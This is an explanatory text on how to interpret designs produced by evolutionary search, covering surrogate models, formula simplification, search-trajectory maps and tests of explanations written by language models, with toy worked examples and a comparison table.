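Thousands of gaits are too many for a person to study one by one. Zhou and colleagues describe work that searches such a map for a small set of rules about what its designs have in common. These rules can summarise the map, but a rule such as "fast gaits use the back legs more" would not explain how the legs produce the speed.

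### Simpler stand-in models

The surrogate (stand-in) models that guide Bayesian optimisation can also help explain designs. Researchers vary a surrogate's inputs to estimate which features affect the score and which depend on each other.

The toy walkers show how this can go wrong. Their true distance is 5 × leg length in metres × swing rate. Near walker B, which has 30 cm legs and two swings a second, a straight-line approximation is:

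distance ≈ 3 + 0.10 × (extra centimetres of leg) + 1.5 × (extra swings per second)

For 50 cm legs and 2.5 swings a second, the approximation predicts 5.75 m, reasonably close to the true 6.25 m. For 100 cm legs and five swings a second, it predicts 14.5 m, but the true distance is 25 m. The approximation treats the effects of leg length and swing rate as separate, but in the toy world longer legs help more when the swing is faster. An engineer who trusted it would misjudge both the distance and how the two features interact.

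A model fitted to an evolutionary search has a related weakness. The search concentrates on designs that scored well, so the model has little data about the rest. *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) describes using sensitivity analysis to find which variables contribute most to a design's score. It adds that it is often difficult to guarantee an evolutionary algorithm's results or estimate their uncertainty.

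### Shorter formulas

When the evolved design is a formula, people can sometimes shorten it without changing what it does. For example, x + y − y is always equal to x. Other simplifications are safe only under some conditions. Replacing xy ÷ y with x gives a different result when y is zero, and dropping a small term can cause errors outside the tested range. In 2x + 0.01x³, the second term adds at most 0.01 when x is between 0 and 1, but at x = 20 it adds 80, twice as much as the first term.

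Researchers can also make a search favour simplicity from the start, as they did with the connection cost for neural networks. Zhou and colleagues list several ways to do this, including fitness functions that reward short descriptions and limits on "bloat", the tendency of evolved programs to grow.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, provide an example of what simplicity can cost. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The data came from this formula:

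y = √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²)

Every time, the search returned y = x₁x₂, which accounted for 99.7% of the variation. This short formula has three symbols, counting every operation, variable and number, while the full one has 14. If a search applied a fixed penalty for each symbol, a penalty of 0.03% of the variation would be enough to rank the short formula above the full one.

The short formula is easy to understand, but it doesn't show that x₀ matters. Suppose x₀ is 30 and the fraction 1/(x₁x₃) is negligible. When x₁x₂ is 400, the full formula gives about 401, so leaving out x₀ hardly matters. When x₁x₂ is 40, the full formula gives 50, and the short one is 20% too low. Someone using the short formula to decide what to measure would ignore x₀.

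One remedy is to treat accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and keep the most accurate formula of each length. People can then see how much accuracy each extra term adds before they choose a formula, instead of setting a penalty for complexity in advance.

### Maps of the search

A search trajectory network is a map of where a search went. Each node is a group of similar designs, and an arrow joins two nodes if the search moved from one to the other. Researchers usually combine many runs in one map to see whether the runs end in the same place. *Large Language Models for the Automated Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (Chacón Sartori, Blum and Ochoa, 2024) maps ten runs each of two algorithms on a difficult test problem. Seven runs of one algorithm converged on the same region, while none of the other algorithm's runs overlapped.

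Early maps grouped designs by genotype. This can exaggerate differences, because programs with different code may do the same thing. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) therefore maps programs by what they do. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025) applies the idea to searches in which language models design optimisation algorithms.

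*Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (Agudelo, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) grouped models by their predictions, which made it possible to compare evolved formulas with neural networks. The distance between two models was the share of cases on which their predictions differed, so two models that disagreed on two cases out of ten were 0.2 apart. For numerical predictions, the paper first sorted the values into ten ranges.

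Over 30 runs on each dataset, the neural networks tended to converge on a common region, while the evolved formulas were scattered. Agudelo and colleagues attribute this to the freer exploration of evolutionary search. But the evolved formulas fitted the data less well, and their search lasted only 40 generations, so some of the scatter may be due to runs that had not finished improving.

The appearance of such a map depends on how similar two designs must be to share a node. With a distance limit of 0.25, designs 0.2 apart can merge into one node, but with a limit of 0.15 they stay separate. The team chose the limit by hand for each dataset to make the maps readable. Node size can also mislead. *Stalling in Space* (2024) points out that a large node may be one the search often passes through without ever staying for more than one generation.

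These maps help explain why a search succeeded or got stuck. They do not explain how the winning design works.

### Explanations written by language models

Chacón Sartori and colleagues also had GPT-4 write reports on such maps. Their software calculated three features of each algorithm's runs and gave them to GPT-4 with rules for judging which algorithm was better. The reports make the maps easier for newcomers to read, but their evidence comes from the software's calculations, and the rules may not suit every problem.

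A fluent explanation can still be wrong, so Mayrhuber and colleagues tested explanations of evolved formulas by turning them back into formulas. One copy of a language model described a formula in words, and a second copy wrote the formula that the description implied. The software compared the two formulas on 200 inputs, and the description passed if their outputs never differed by more than a small tolerance. If it failed, the first copy wrote a more detailed description. There were five levels of detail, from a general trend to a full account of every term.

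Descriptions passed in 84% of 250 runs, and in 62% of runs on the hardest dataset. Most of those that passed did so at the second level, where the instructions asked only for each term and the direction of its effect. Direction alone does not determine a formula, since "y rises as x rises" fits both y = 2x and y = 5x. Many of the descriptions that passed must therefore have also included numbers, and some may have been little more than the formula written out in words.

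The test checks whether a description matches the formula, not whether the formula fits the data well. On one dataset the formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation, yet 90% of the descriptions passed. No one tested whether people understood the descriptions. On four of the five datasets, the level of detail needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and a stronger one might well do better.

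Language models that take part in a search can explain their own suggestions. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested these explanations using Contexto, a game in which players look for a hidden word. The game ranks every guess by how similar its meaning is to the hidden word's, with the hidden word at rank 1. Three small language models proposed guesses in an evolutionary search. For each guess, they gave a reason and estimated its chance of reaching the top 100.

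The models were far too confident. On average, they gave their proposals a 48% to 75% chance of reaching the top 100, depending on the model, but only 7% to 12% did. The model that was best at telling its better proposals from its worse ones also had the least accurate probabilities.

Normally, the models were given the parent guess's reason before proposing a mutation. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 mutations with the original reason, an unrelated reason, meaningless filler or no reason, and found no detectable difference in the words proposed or their ranks. A reason also could not have caused its own guess, because the models wrote the guess first.

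Written reasons might matter more when stronger models write programs, since a comment can contain a useful technical idea. The same kind of replay could test this. Until someone runs that test, sensible written reasons throughout a lineage are not good evidence of why the search took the path it did.

### Which method answers which question

Most of these methods can only suggest what might make a design fail under new conditions, so someone still has to test it under those conditions.

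| Method | What does the design do in the situations it could meet? | Which parts cause which effects? | Will it keep working when conditions change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Covers only the situations tested | Identifies necessary parts, but can miss spares | Shows which broken parts it can survive |
| Lineage analysis | Little help | Suggests causes, which reversing a mutation can test | May reveal conditions its ancestors never met |
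| Dynamical analysis | Can predict untested situations for small systems | Yes, including effects that depend on timing and surroundings | Can predict the effect of changes that the equations include |
| Quality-diversity map | Shows the range of possible designs, not everything one design does | No | Offers alternatives to try after damage |
| Stand-in model | Approximate, and best near the data used to fit it | Estimates which features matter | Unreliable far from that data |
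| Simplifying a formula | Exact only if the simplification is exact | Makes the role of each term easier to see | Dropped terms may start to matter |
| Selection for simplicity | Makes the design easier to check | Makes causes easier to trace | The search may have left out something that matters elsewhere |
| Map of the search | No | No | No |
| Language-model explanation | Reliable only if someone checks it against the design | Same limit | Needs separate tests |
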